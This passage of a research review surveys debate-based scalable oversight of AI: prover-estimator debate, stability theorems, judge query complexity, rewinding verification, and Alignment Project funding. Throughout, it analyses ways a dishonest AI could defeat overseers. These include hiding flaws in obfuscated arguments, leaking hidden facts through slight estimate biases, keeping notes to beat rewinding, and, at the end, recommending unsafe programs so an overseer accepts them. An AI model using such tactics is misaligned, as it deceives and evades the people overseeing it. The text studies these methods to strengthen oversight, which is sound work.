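2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims and gives a rule for combining their answers.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability. It can also say how the subclaims are related, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
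4. A random draw based on these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the results into a verdict on the current claim.
5. The prover gains points if this verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
6. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it wants to challenge, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
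7. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and that judgement replaces the random draw. The prover has to produce the evidence for it without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its story.

In earlier recursive debates, the opponent chose which part of the argument to examine. Here the prover chooses, so the estimator never has to locate anything. The prover's score for each round is

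$$R_k = r^k a_k (v_k - p_k)$$

The rounds count down from *k* = *d*, the number of times the debate splits a claim, to *k* = 0, where a person judges. The estimator's probability for the current claim is *p*ₖ. The verdict, *v*ₖ, is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The prover's challenge, *a*ₖ, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Because *r* is less than 1, later rounds count for more. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

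Suppose the estimator gives the final subclaim an 80% chance of being true and the prover calls that too high. The prover gains 0.8 if the person judges the subclaim false and loses 0.2 if the person judges it true. The prover therefore gains on average only if the real chance is below 80%.

The prover also gets a small reward of *r*ᵈ⁺¹ at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. When the estimator's probabilities are good, this rewards the prover for answering the main question correctly.

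### Why hiding a flaw earns nothing

In the 100-step argument, the estimator can determine that exactly one step is false but not which one. It gives each step a 99% chance of being true, specifies that exactly one is false, and gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true. Every random draw then contains one false step, so the verdict is always "false", which matches the 0%. The prover has no inconsistency to exploit and cannot earn the starting reward.

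The prover must now choose a step for a person to judge. It can't locate the flaw either, so its chosen step is true 99% of the time. If it calls the estimate of 99% too low, its average gain is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

Calling the estimate too high also gives zero, so this argument gains nothing here, although it won 99 times out of 100 in the old debate.

A prover that knew which step was false could choose it, call the 99% estimate too high and gain 0.99. The proof deals with this by letting the estimator consult the prover. If the prover's behaviour reveals which step is false, the estimator can use that information to lower the step's probability.

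In general, the proof builds the estimator by repeated correction. It starts with equal probabilities for all possible sets of answers, then repeatedly finds a way the prover could tell the estimates from the truth and adjusts them to remove it. Reducing the prover's advantage to δ takes a number of corrections proportional to 1/δ². The finished estimates can be far from the truth, as 99% is for the false step, but the prover can't gain from the difference on average.

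This only works if the two players know roughly the same things. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the protocol for other researchers, one of whom asked what would stop the prover hiding a flaw from the estimator. Irving replied that the players should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

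### Why honest arguments need stability

The estimator can raise the same doubts about a true argument. Suppose that all 100 steps are true and that the conclusion needs every one. An estimator that gives each step 99%, and treats the steps as independent, gives the whole argument

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The estimator is off by one percentage point on each step, yet it gives a true conclusion a probability of only 37%. If it treats exactly one step as false, that probability falls to 0% with the same small errors. An honest prover can challenge any estimate as too low, but gains only 0.01 when a person confirms the step.

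The protocol therefore works well only for arguments with stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. The 2025 version defined this with two numbers. Let *p*ᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim *i*, given the answers to earlier subclaims, and let *q*ᵢ be the estimator's. The rule *M* that combines the subclaims is (ε, ρ)-stable if

$$\big|\Pr_{p}[M=1]-\Pr_{q}[M=1]\big| < \rho\varepsilon \quad \text{whenever every } |p_i-q_i|<\varepsilon$$

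Here ε (below ½) limits the error in each subclaim, and ρ (between 0 and 1) limits how much of that error reaches the conclusion. Because ρ is below 1, the conclusion has to be more reliable than the subclaims, which excludes any argument in which errors add up, including most proofs.

The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, written with three more researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin, corrects the main theorem and attributes the error to this definition of stability. The old definition limited the estimator's error on each subclaim given the earlier answers, while the new one limits only the overall error on each subclaim, so it also covers an estimator who thinks that several subclaims will fail together.

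The difference matters even when only three pieces of evidence decide a claim by majority vote. If the estimator gives each piece a 10% chance of being wrong and treats them as independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If it keeps the 10% for each piece but assumes that exactly two are wrong whenever any is, the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

Under the new definition, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims can never shift the conclusion by more than ρε. The number ρ can now be greater than 1, and the protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ. For the three pieces of evidence, ρ is 1.5. Applying the definition to 100 subclaims shows how much the shape of an argument matters:

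| | All 100 must be true | More than half must be true |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 100 | 2 |
| Conclusion if each gets 99%, independently | 37% | almost 100% |
| Lowest possible conclusion if each gets 99% | 0% | 98% |
| Honest prover's guaranteed score after one split | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

Having several pieces of evidence for each step can also make a long chain more reliable. If each of the 100 steps has three independent pieces of evidence, each 99% reliable, and the majority decides, a step fails only about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 100 steps hold then rises from 37% to 97%. If the three pieces come from a single source and fail together, the chance stays at 37%.

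The 2025 version of the paper generalises this idea, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It calls a problem *s*-supported if every human judgement in the argument has *s* independent pieces of evidence behind it, and argues that majority votes make the argument stable when *s* is large enough. The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, so somebody has to establish this by other means.

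Instability mainly makes the system less useful, but evidence wrongly treated as independent can make it unsafe. If three studies share a faulty dataset but are counted separately, they could outweigh the correct evidence, and the debate would then reward the wrong answer.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let μ be the distribution from which the questions *x* come, *L*(*x*) the correct answer, *A*(*x*) the prover's answer and *V* the prover's total score. The completeness theorem covers an honest prover and needs two conditions. The argument must be ρ-stable, and the prover must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them the honest prover can secure an average score of

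$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

This holds against any estimator, however powerful. The right-hand column of the table, where ρ is 2 and there is one split, shows why. An estimator that gives the true conclusion 0% avoids the 0.25 loss from the starting reward. But to be consistent, it must then give the pieces of evidence an average estimate of 50%. The prover picks one with an estimate of 50% or lower, a person confirms it, and the estimator loses at least 0.5.

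The soundness theorem covers every prover, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator that limits its average score to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The estimator can shrink the margin η by doing more computation. This theorem doesn't require a stable argument or a prover that knows the answers to its subclaims, so it covers obfuscated arguments.

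Together, the two results give an honest prover an advantage, but its size depends on ρ. With one split and a ρ of 2, an honest prover can get at least 0.25 where the conditions hold, while one that is right on 80% of questions gets at most 0.20 plus η. With a ρ of 100, the figures are 0.0001 and 0.00008 plus η, so η has to be 2,500 times smaller to distinguish the two provers. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², so it becomes about six million times larger.

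The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, because the estimator has to consider every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. A real prover would therefore have to split its argument into only a few pieces at a time, which adds rounds and shrinks the score again.

A further theorem describes where training should end up, using a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best reply. If η is small enough and training gets close enough to such an equilibrium, the prover is wrong on fewer than 5γ of the questions. With a γ of 1%, it would be right more than 95% of the time. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues designed a version in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the other player does.

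These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the safety case must separately address a model that chooses when to make errors.

### Limits of the proof

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes what the institute considered unfinished in the 2025 version of the protocol. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, so a company would have to spend more on checking its model's answers than on producing them. Nobody has shown how much of this extra computation is unavoidable.

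The proof that a good estimator exists also relies on a procedure that repeatedly corrects estimates by comparing them with the true answers, which could take exponential time to find. The resulting estimator is fairly small, but the proof gives no practical way to find it. UK AISI suspects that any general proof will need an exponential-time step, and asks for a proof of this or for reasonable assumptions that would avoid that step.

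The honest prover's job is also hard, because it must judge probabilities accurately enough to see which subclaim the estimator is most mistaken about and challenge that one. Knowing that a claim is true isn't enough if the prover can't tell which of the estimator's doubts is causing the error.

Most real arguments also contain at least one unstable step. For example, a prover may have to decide what a vague question means before offering several pieces of evidence, and a mistake there undermines all of them. The theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, including the estimator. UK AISI calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

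The protocol also drops counterarguments. In the original form of debate, a reviewer who knew of an input that crashed a program could show it to the judge. An estimator can only give the program a low probability of being correct, which stops the prover from benefiting from the bug but doesn't tell the judge what the bug is.

A commenter on the 2025 summary pointed out that human judgements are not always consistent, so a prover could lead the debate to a point where those judgements conflict. The estimator would then lose points for inconsistency if it predicted the human answers, or for disagreeing with the human if it stayed consistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and pointed to the separate work on human error.

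Finally, the theorems cover correctness, not honesty. On many questions no debate can establish the right answer, so the theorems guarantee nothing, and UK AISI warns that "the debate could output anything". It would prefer a protocol that returned the model's actual best guess. It tentatively defines a model as honest if no small program with access to the model can distinguish the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A model could give wrong answers and still pass this test, as long as it didn't know they were wrong.

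### How much of the original problem remains

Barnes, who with Christiano had first described obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the technical work but unconvinced that it solved the problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes wrote that the work should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that split up questions, and called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

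Barnes accepted that an overseer could be safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, but objected that it would then also ignore true arguments that look just like the false ones. The 100-step example supports this objection. The estimator can give both the true and the false chain 0%, and the honest prover can then win only a tiny reward under the protocol.

The paper claims only to mitigate the problem under stability assumptions, which is more modest than its title. The protocol can help a research system only if many true results have several independent lines of support.

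Nobody has measured how common such results are. Jacob Pfau of the institute suggested starting with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

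### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) of Harvard trained language models to play the game using the QuALITY story questions. Both players started from the same small Llama model, with one billion parameters, and the researchers later tried versions with three and eight billion. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google served as the judge in place of a human.

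They trained the estimator in every round, using the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts on the subclaims as the loss, and updated the prover every fifth round. The 2025 paper had recommended this kind of schedule so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to it. In the theory, however, the estimator learns from a zero-sum score, not directly from the verdicts.

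Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly zero or negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and did no better.

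Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural, because good incentives in theory do not guarantee that ordinary training will find the right strategy. They do not think the failures refute the theory. The theory does have this gap, since it proves that a good estimator exists without showing how to train one. But the experiment is weak evidence that the gap caused these failures. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among the likely causes, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point, so they never saw how a capable one would behave.

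They also did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They suggest first training the estimator alone on a curated set of clear subclaims until its probabilities are reliable. The two players could then train together, and testing them on long arguments with a hidden flaw would make sense only after that worked.

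## Proofs about how much a judge must check and when honesty wins

In Guan and Hou's experiment, small trained models were far from playing prover-estimator debate well. Four theoretical papers from 2026 instead assume capable players and examine how much of a debate the judge has to read, when random sampling is enough to catch a lie, what a truthful debater can still get past the judge, and whether oversight needs a second debater.

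### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Haifa and Rutgers University, uses a measure called debate query complexity (DQC). DQC is the smallest number of bits (single 0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right answer every time. It includes what the judge reads to learn which step to check, even if the judge checks only one step of a million-step argument. The debate itself can be any length. The paper names no funder.

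The basic method is cross-examination. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a long computation made of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is false, at least one output does not follow from its two inputs, and Bob gives the number of that gate. The judge reads the number, looks up the gate's output and two inputs in Alice's record, and checks them against the rule for that gate. For a computation with *m* gates, this gives

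$$\text{DQC} \le \log_2 m + 3$$

If Alice's record has a million symbols, Bob needs 20 bits to name one of them, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge therefore reads 23 bits in total. A record a thousand times longer would add only ten more bits.

The same method also works on the judge's own reasoning. In the 2018 form of debate, the judge reads the whole exchange and does a quick computation to pick the winner. Here Alice writes out that computation too, Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The main theorem follows from this:

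$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \text{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

The left side is every problem that an efficient debate can decide. (The "/poly" means the players may also use fixed advice for each question length.) The right side is every problem *f* for which the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, *n*.

No protocol can do much better. If each bit the judge reads determines where to look next, the judge can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different bits in ℓ readings. If any bit of a million-bit question could change the answer, the judge must be able to reach every bit, which takes about 20 readings. Letting the judge read at random and be wrong up to a third of the time saves only about three readings.

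According to the paper, a judge needs around 20 readings for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum. The proved upper limit depends on the length of the judge's original computation. If that computation took *n*² gates, where *n* is the number of bits in the question, the limit would still be only 43 readings.

These figures assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the faulty gate, so the theorem does not cover obfuscated arguments. They also assume a judge who knows the computation in advance, follows the rules exactly and never misreads. A person who misread 1% of bits would make at least one mistake in about 21% of 23-bit checks, and misreading one digit of Bob's number would send them to a different gate, which may well be sound.

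Twenty-three bits is also less than three letters of ordinary text. To judge a disputed step in a medical argument, a person would have to understand the step and its context, and the theorem doesn't measure that effort. The paper's list of open problems includes questions about human judgement and about debaters with limited power.

### Catching a lie by sampling

Cross-examination fails if Bob doesn't know which step is false. Li and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind, designed a protocol that doesn't require him to know this. Two of the researchers had support from a Coefficient Giving grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and from an institute backed by the US National Science Foundation.

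Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Her answers must support the original claim under a combining rule that everyone accepted beforehand. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one. After *d* splits, a person judges the subclaim that remains.

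Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says 66 do, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. If she had said 50, a single wrong paper could reverse the result, and Bob's chance might be only one in 50.

Fractional block sensitivity turns this into a number for any combining rule. A "sensitive block" is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block *B* add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

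$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

Three subclaims are enough to show how it works:

| Combining rule | Alice's answers | Weights | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer, if Alice's claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | true, true, true | ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 | at least 2 in 3 |
| Majority | true, true, false | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | at least 1 in 2 |
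| All must be true | true, true, true | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | at least 1 in 3 |

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

The same ρ measures stability in prover-estimator debate, where a majority of three also has a ρ of 1.5. For any combining rule, the smallest total weight equals the largest factor by which the rule can magnify small errors in the subclaims.

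Each split multiplies Bob's chance of exposing a false claim by at least 1/ρ, so the players may have to repeat the debate many times. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, a false claim has at least a 1 in 64 chance of failing in each run, and about 290 runs would catch it with 99% probability. Each run takes one human judgement. If every split had 99 subclaims, checking all of them would take 970,299 judgements.

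Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that it is optimal for each particular argument, not just for the hardest ones. For any given argument, a checker that can only question the human judge and observe the answers needs at least on the order of ρᵈ questions. If it asks too few, there is always some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion and that it will probably miss, however it spreads its questions. In the example, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 questions, even if it can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different.

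The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, while a good estimator in the older protocol has to adapt to the prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they trained no models.

The new protocol covers the same arguments as the old one, so Barnes's objection still applies. An honest Alice whose true claim depends on 100 separate steps would lose for making a fragile argument. She must also know the right answer to every subclaim, though Bob only has to understand how the subclaims fit together.

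Random mistakes by the judge would also be a problem. If a person misjudged 1% of the final subclaims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 290 runs about 95% of the time. The overseer would have to compare failure rates rather than rely on a single loss. In the example, these rates could be as close as 1% for an honest Alice and 2.5% for a dishonest one.

### What a winning debater can still convey

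Even a protocol that always produced the right verdict would leave debaters some choice over how to argue. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is with evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge would reach the right verdict but also come away with an impression about the maintenance that nobody had tested. The researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and collaborated with the Australian AI Safety Institute. They received funding from the Australian industry department.

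Their model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for uncertain human answers. Debater A claims that a procedure, which may include questions to people, would answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. The debate follows the procedure one bit at a time:

1. A estimates the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. A and B jointly produce a random number that neither controls, and it sets the bit according to A's estimate.
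3. B either lets the debate continue or stops it and challenges the estimate.
4. If B challenges, the judge takes fresh samples of that step. A wins if the estimate was close enough, and B wins if it was not.
5. If B never challenges, the last bit decides the winner.

A's winning chance is the probability, over all this randomness, that the judge rules for A. When the claim is true, an honest A is guaranteed a winning chance of at least two-thirds. An honest A can lose without making a mistake because the procedure under debate sometimes answers "no". If it answers "yes" 80% of the time, A's winning chance against an honest B is between 78.7% and 81.3%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict would make such losses rarer.

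The weakness comes from the tolerance in step 4. A can raise all its estimates slightly if some hidden fact is true and lower them all slightly if it is false. Each estimate remains acceptable, but the pattern gradually reveals the fact. In the most favourable case the theorem covers, A can shift each estimate by up to about 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on the chance of winning. The information A is proved to leak grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift, so A would need millions of rounds to reveal much with a shift this small.

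As a partial remedy, the researchers let B challenge A's average error over a window of recent rounds. A window of 256 rounds is long enough to expose a steady shift of 0.04 points, and a biased A's chance of winning falls below 1%. However, the judge has to do more work, and an honest A's guaranteed chance of winning drops from two-thirds to three-fifths. The remedy also works only against a steady bias, because A could keep the average error near zero by alternating between high and low estimates in an order that depends on the hidden fact.

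The paper measures how much information a transcript contains, but doesn't test whether a human judge would notice that information or be misled by it. Its mathematical channel is also much narrower than the one in the bridge example, where the debater chooses evidence in ordinary language. The theorem shows that a correct verdict does not rule out hidden influence, but it gives little idea of how strong that influence would be in a real debate.

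### Questioning a model that cannot remember

Debate also depends on one of the debaters arguing for the right answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, drops this assumption and uses a single model, the prover, which tries to convince a verifier. The method works for "robust" computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers they rely on, such as human judgements, are changed. But the verifier does much more work than the judge in a debate.

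Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced that work by letting the overseer save the model's state and restore it later, which an overseer can't do with a person. The researchers work at MIT, the Technion, RESI and Succinct. The US National Science Foundation and the UK AISI's Alignment Project funded the research, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) partly supported one of the researchers.

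Suppose a model reports that it has combined the answers to 60 million small questions. The verifier can ask to see only a few of them, and a dishonest model could invent each one to fit what the verifier had already asked. To prevent this, the verifier saves the model's state once its answers are fixed, asks for one, restores the saved state and asks for the next. The restored state contains no record of the earlier requests, so the model can't adapt to them. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset.

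The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers. Robustness means that if the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. With an ε of 0.3, a sample of six would miss all the errors at most about 12% of the time, and a sample of 80 would miss them less than one time in a trillion. Further checks, based on error-correcting codes, confirm that the model combined the answers correctly.

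For a proof of concept, Guan and colleagues returned to handwritten digits. As in the 2018 debate experiment, a small classifier guessed a digit from six visible pixels. The computation asked the classifier about many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The largest test used 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million:

| | Running the whole computation | Checking it with rewinding |
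|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers needed by the verifier | 67 million | 80 |
| Verifier's time | 15.5 milliseconds | about 1.9 milliseconds |
| Prover's time | not needed | about 0.9 seconds |

The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 answers, almost regardless of the size of the test. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation alone. This ratio would probably be lower in the intended use, because the classifier's answers came from a prepared table and took almost no time to look up. If each answer required a person or a large model, getting the answers would take more time than the prover's extra arithmetic.

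Guan and colleagues point out that this test did not need their protocol, because a verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many sets of pixels directly, with no prover. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the experiment included no such questions. The team also chose 50 images on which the vote was fairly robust, and assumed that saving and restoring the prover takes no time, although copying the state of a large model does.

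### From proofs to trained networks

Rewinding has essentially the same theoretical power as an older method in which a verifier questions two provers who cannot talk to each other. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) had already tried methods of this kind with trained networks. Both were at the University of Oxford, and their funders included OpenAI, the Long-Term Future Fund and a British research council.

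In a conventional proof system, a mathematician designs the verifier's questions. Hammond and Adam-Day instead trained the verifier on examples with known answers so that it learned what to ask. In their main test, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters.

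After eight rounds of training, all the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one prover, or two separate provers, worked best and raised accuracy by around 11%. Debate did less well at first, partly because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. The researchers corrected for this by replacing the verifier's guess with the true answer in some training examples. Debate then left particularly few programs that the verifier got wrong every time, but the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate. The benefit of a protocol therefore depended heavily on the training method, which the theory of how powerful each protocol is does not account for.

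Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these methods lose the strength of the underlying theory when applied to machine learning, and that nobody should treat them as a guarantee of safety. Training also rewards provers for misleading the verifier, which could produce models better at manipulating people.

### Do the theorems apply to real models and judges?

Treating human judgement as a black box that returns answers lets theorists prove results without a theory of how people think. They can also prove that some kinds of protocol are impossible. Li and colleagues' lower bound, for instance, rules out any protocol that relies only on asking the black box questions and needs much less checking. The UK institute's theorists don't claim that proofs are enough. Their summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and evidence that training explores enough as separate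 requirements.

*The limits of AI safety via debate* raised an early objection that some concepts might be obvious to an advanced AI but beyond even smart humans. Rohin Shah replied that a judge above a certain level of ability could in principle follow any concept through debate, because the debaters would have to take the judge down only one path through the explanation, even if the full explanation were exponentially large. The author withdrew the objection in principle but still expected practical trouble with ideas that would take generations to explain.

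In a more damaging criticism, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in what it has learned about the world. Existing proofs mostly assume that debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas models in training have to learn this from verdicts. The researchers are at the Vector Institute, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, McMaster University and York University. Their funders include Canada's natural sciences research council, ARIA and Coefficient Giving.

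One of their examples shows how the usual goal of winning can fail during training. A debater that tries to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer any strategy, because a perfectly informed opponent would beat all of them. It may therefore leave a false answer unchallenged, and the other debater wins and keeps giving that answer. In a game with two answers and two arguments, this happens with probability one in four, and every later answer is wrong. If the debater is penalised only for losing rounds it could have won, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

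Even that correction does not always work. Lechner and colleagues constructed another problem in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest studying cooperative training further. But the comparison assumes that both cooperating debaters want to find the right answer, which an overseer can't take for granted.

Their result about faulty judges is harder to dismiss. On some problems, debaters could learn from a perfect judge with at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts raise the number of mistakes to something proportional to *k* times *d*. If *d* is 20, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 2,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes eventually grows roughly in step with the number of wrong labels. Debaters are more vulnerable because they see only the judge's verdicts,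 never the correct answers.

The researchers constructed these as worst cases, and judging may be easier in practice. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, training a critic alongside the solver kept a fallible judge reliable for longer. But the judge favoured long arguments until the researchers limited their length, and proofs about rule-following judges do not cover this weakness.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes a middle course by including the judge's mistakes in the guarantee. It requires two rates for each use: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. This makes the assumption about people explicit, but someone still has to measure both rates, which may rise once a model learns which mistakes people make.

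The impossibility results are therefore easier to apply to real systems than the guarantees. If an ideal checker with an honest assistant needs ρᵈ questions, a tired person will not be able to check the same argument with far fewer. The guarantee that 23 bits are enough holds only if the opponent finds the error and the judge reads it correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether debates between real language models need as little checking as the theory predicts.

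## The Alignment Project and its grants to outside researchers

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund to bring specialists such as psychologists and economists into AI alignment. Proofs about debate assume that human judges make mistakes at some limited rate, which still has to be measured, and psychologists know how to run such experiments. Economists have long studied when people gain by revealing some facts and holding back others. In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Irving said progress in the field was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

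### The funders

The fund started with over £15 million and reached £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names these backers:

| | At the launch | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public and research bodies | UK AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
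| Technology companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The announcement does not list amounts for the other backers, so the companies' combined share is unclear.

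The Alignment Project is large for this field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million, though grantees had up to two years to spend their grants.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get advice from UK AISI staff and a share of computing power worth up to £5 million, according to the launch announcement reprinted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Companies could also apply, but might receive an equity investment instead of a grant.

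### Oversight as a problem for psychologists

UK AISI sorted the open problems in the Alignment Project's research agenda for applicants by discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI explained that it covered those areas in more detail because its staff had worked on them most, not because it considered them more important.

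UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* treats oversight as the problem of getting good ratings from fallible people. For example, several people might have to rate a program when they can't tell from reading it whether it will run. One question is whether to give confident ratings more weight.

If raters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

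Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 79% of the time. The formula gives the first rater a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so the first always outvotes the other two and accuracy rises to 90%. But if the first rater is overconfident and is really right only 60% of the time, weighting lowers accuracy from 65% to 60%. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that all three raters share.

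*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides some evidence on pooling judgments. With a weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after people read a debate. This 19.5-point gain was only slightly larger than the 16.3-point gain for people judging alone. People who were very confident after the debate were more often right, as weighting requires. For AI judges, neither voting nor discussion significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges.

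Another question on the agenda is whether raters should talk to each other first. In the same study, discussion among similar judges tended to favour the wrong answer. Outnumbered judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. This pattern reversed in more diverse panels, so who takes part may matter as much as whether they talk.

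Another set of problems is for psychologists, who would test debate protocols on people when language models can't yet carry them out. UK AISI suggested having people play prover-estimator debate, which nobody had tested at the time. It also proposed making small changes to a protocol's inputs and measuring how much the outcome changes, to test the stability that the theory assumes. UK AISI knew of no earlier experiments on this stability.

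Some protocols are hard to reproduce with people. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. One side questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient. A person can't return to an earlier state of mind. A teammate who has read only the first part of the debate could stand in, but might have understood the argument differently.

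### Oversight as a problem for economists

In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI asks what an AI with its own aims would choose to reveal, and cites a 2011 model of persuasion by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In that model, a sender who knows the facts commits to a rule for reporting them, and a receiver who knows the rule decides what to do.

Suppose an AI has written 1,000 programs, of which 300 are safe, and is trying to get its overseer to accept as many as possible. Only the AI can tell which are safe. The overseer accepts a program only if it has at least a 50% chance of being safe, so with no further information, the overseer would reject them all. The AI therefore recommends all 300 safe programs and 300 of the unsafe ones. Each recommended program has a 50% chance of being safe, so the overseer accepts all 600.

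The overseer has an accurate idea of the odds and still gains nothing. Accepting 300 unsafe programs is as many mistakes as rejecting 300 safe ones. More generally, if there are *s* safe programs and the overseer requires a probability of at least *t*, the number of unsafe programs the AI can slip in is at most

$$s\,\frac{1-t}{t}$$

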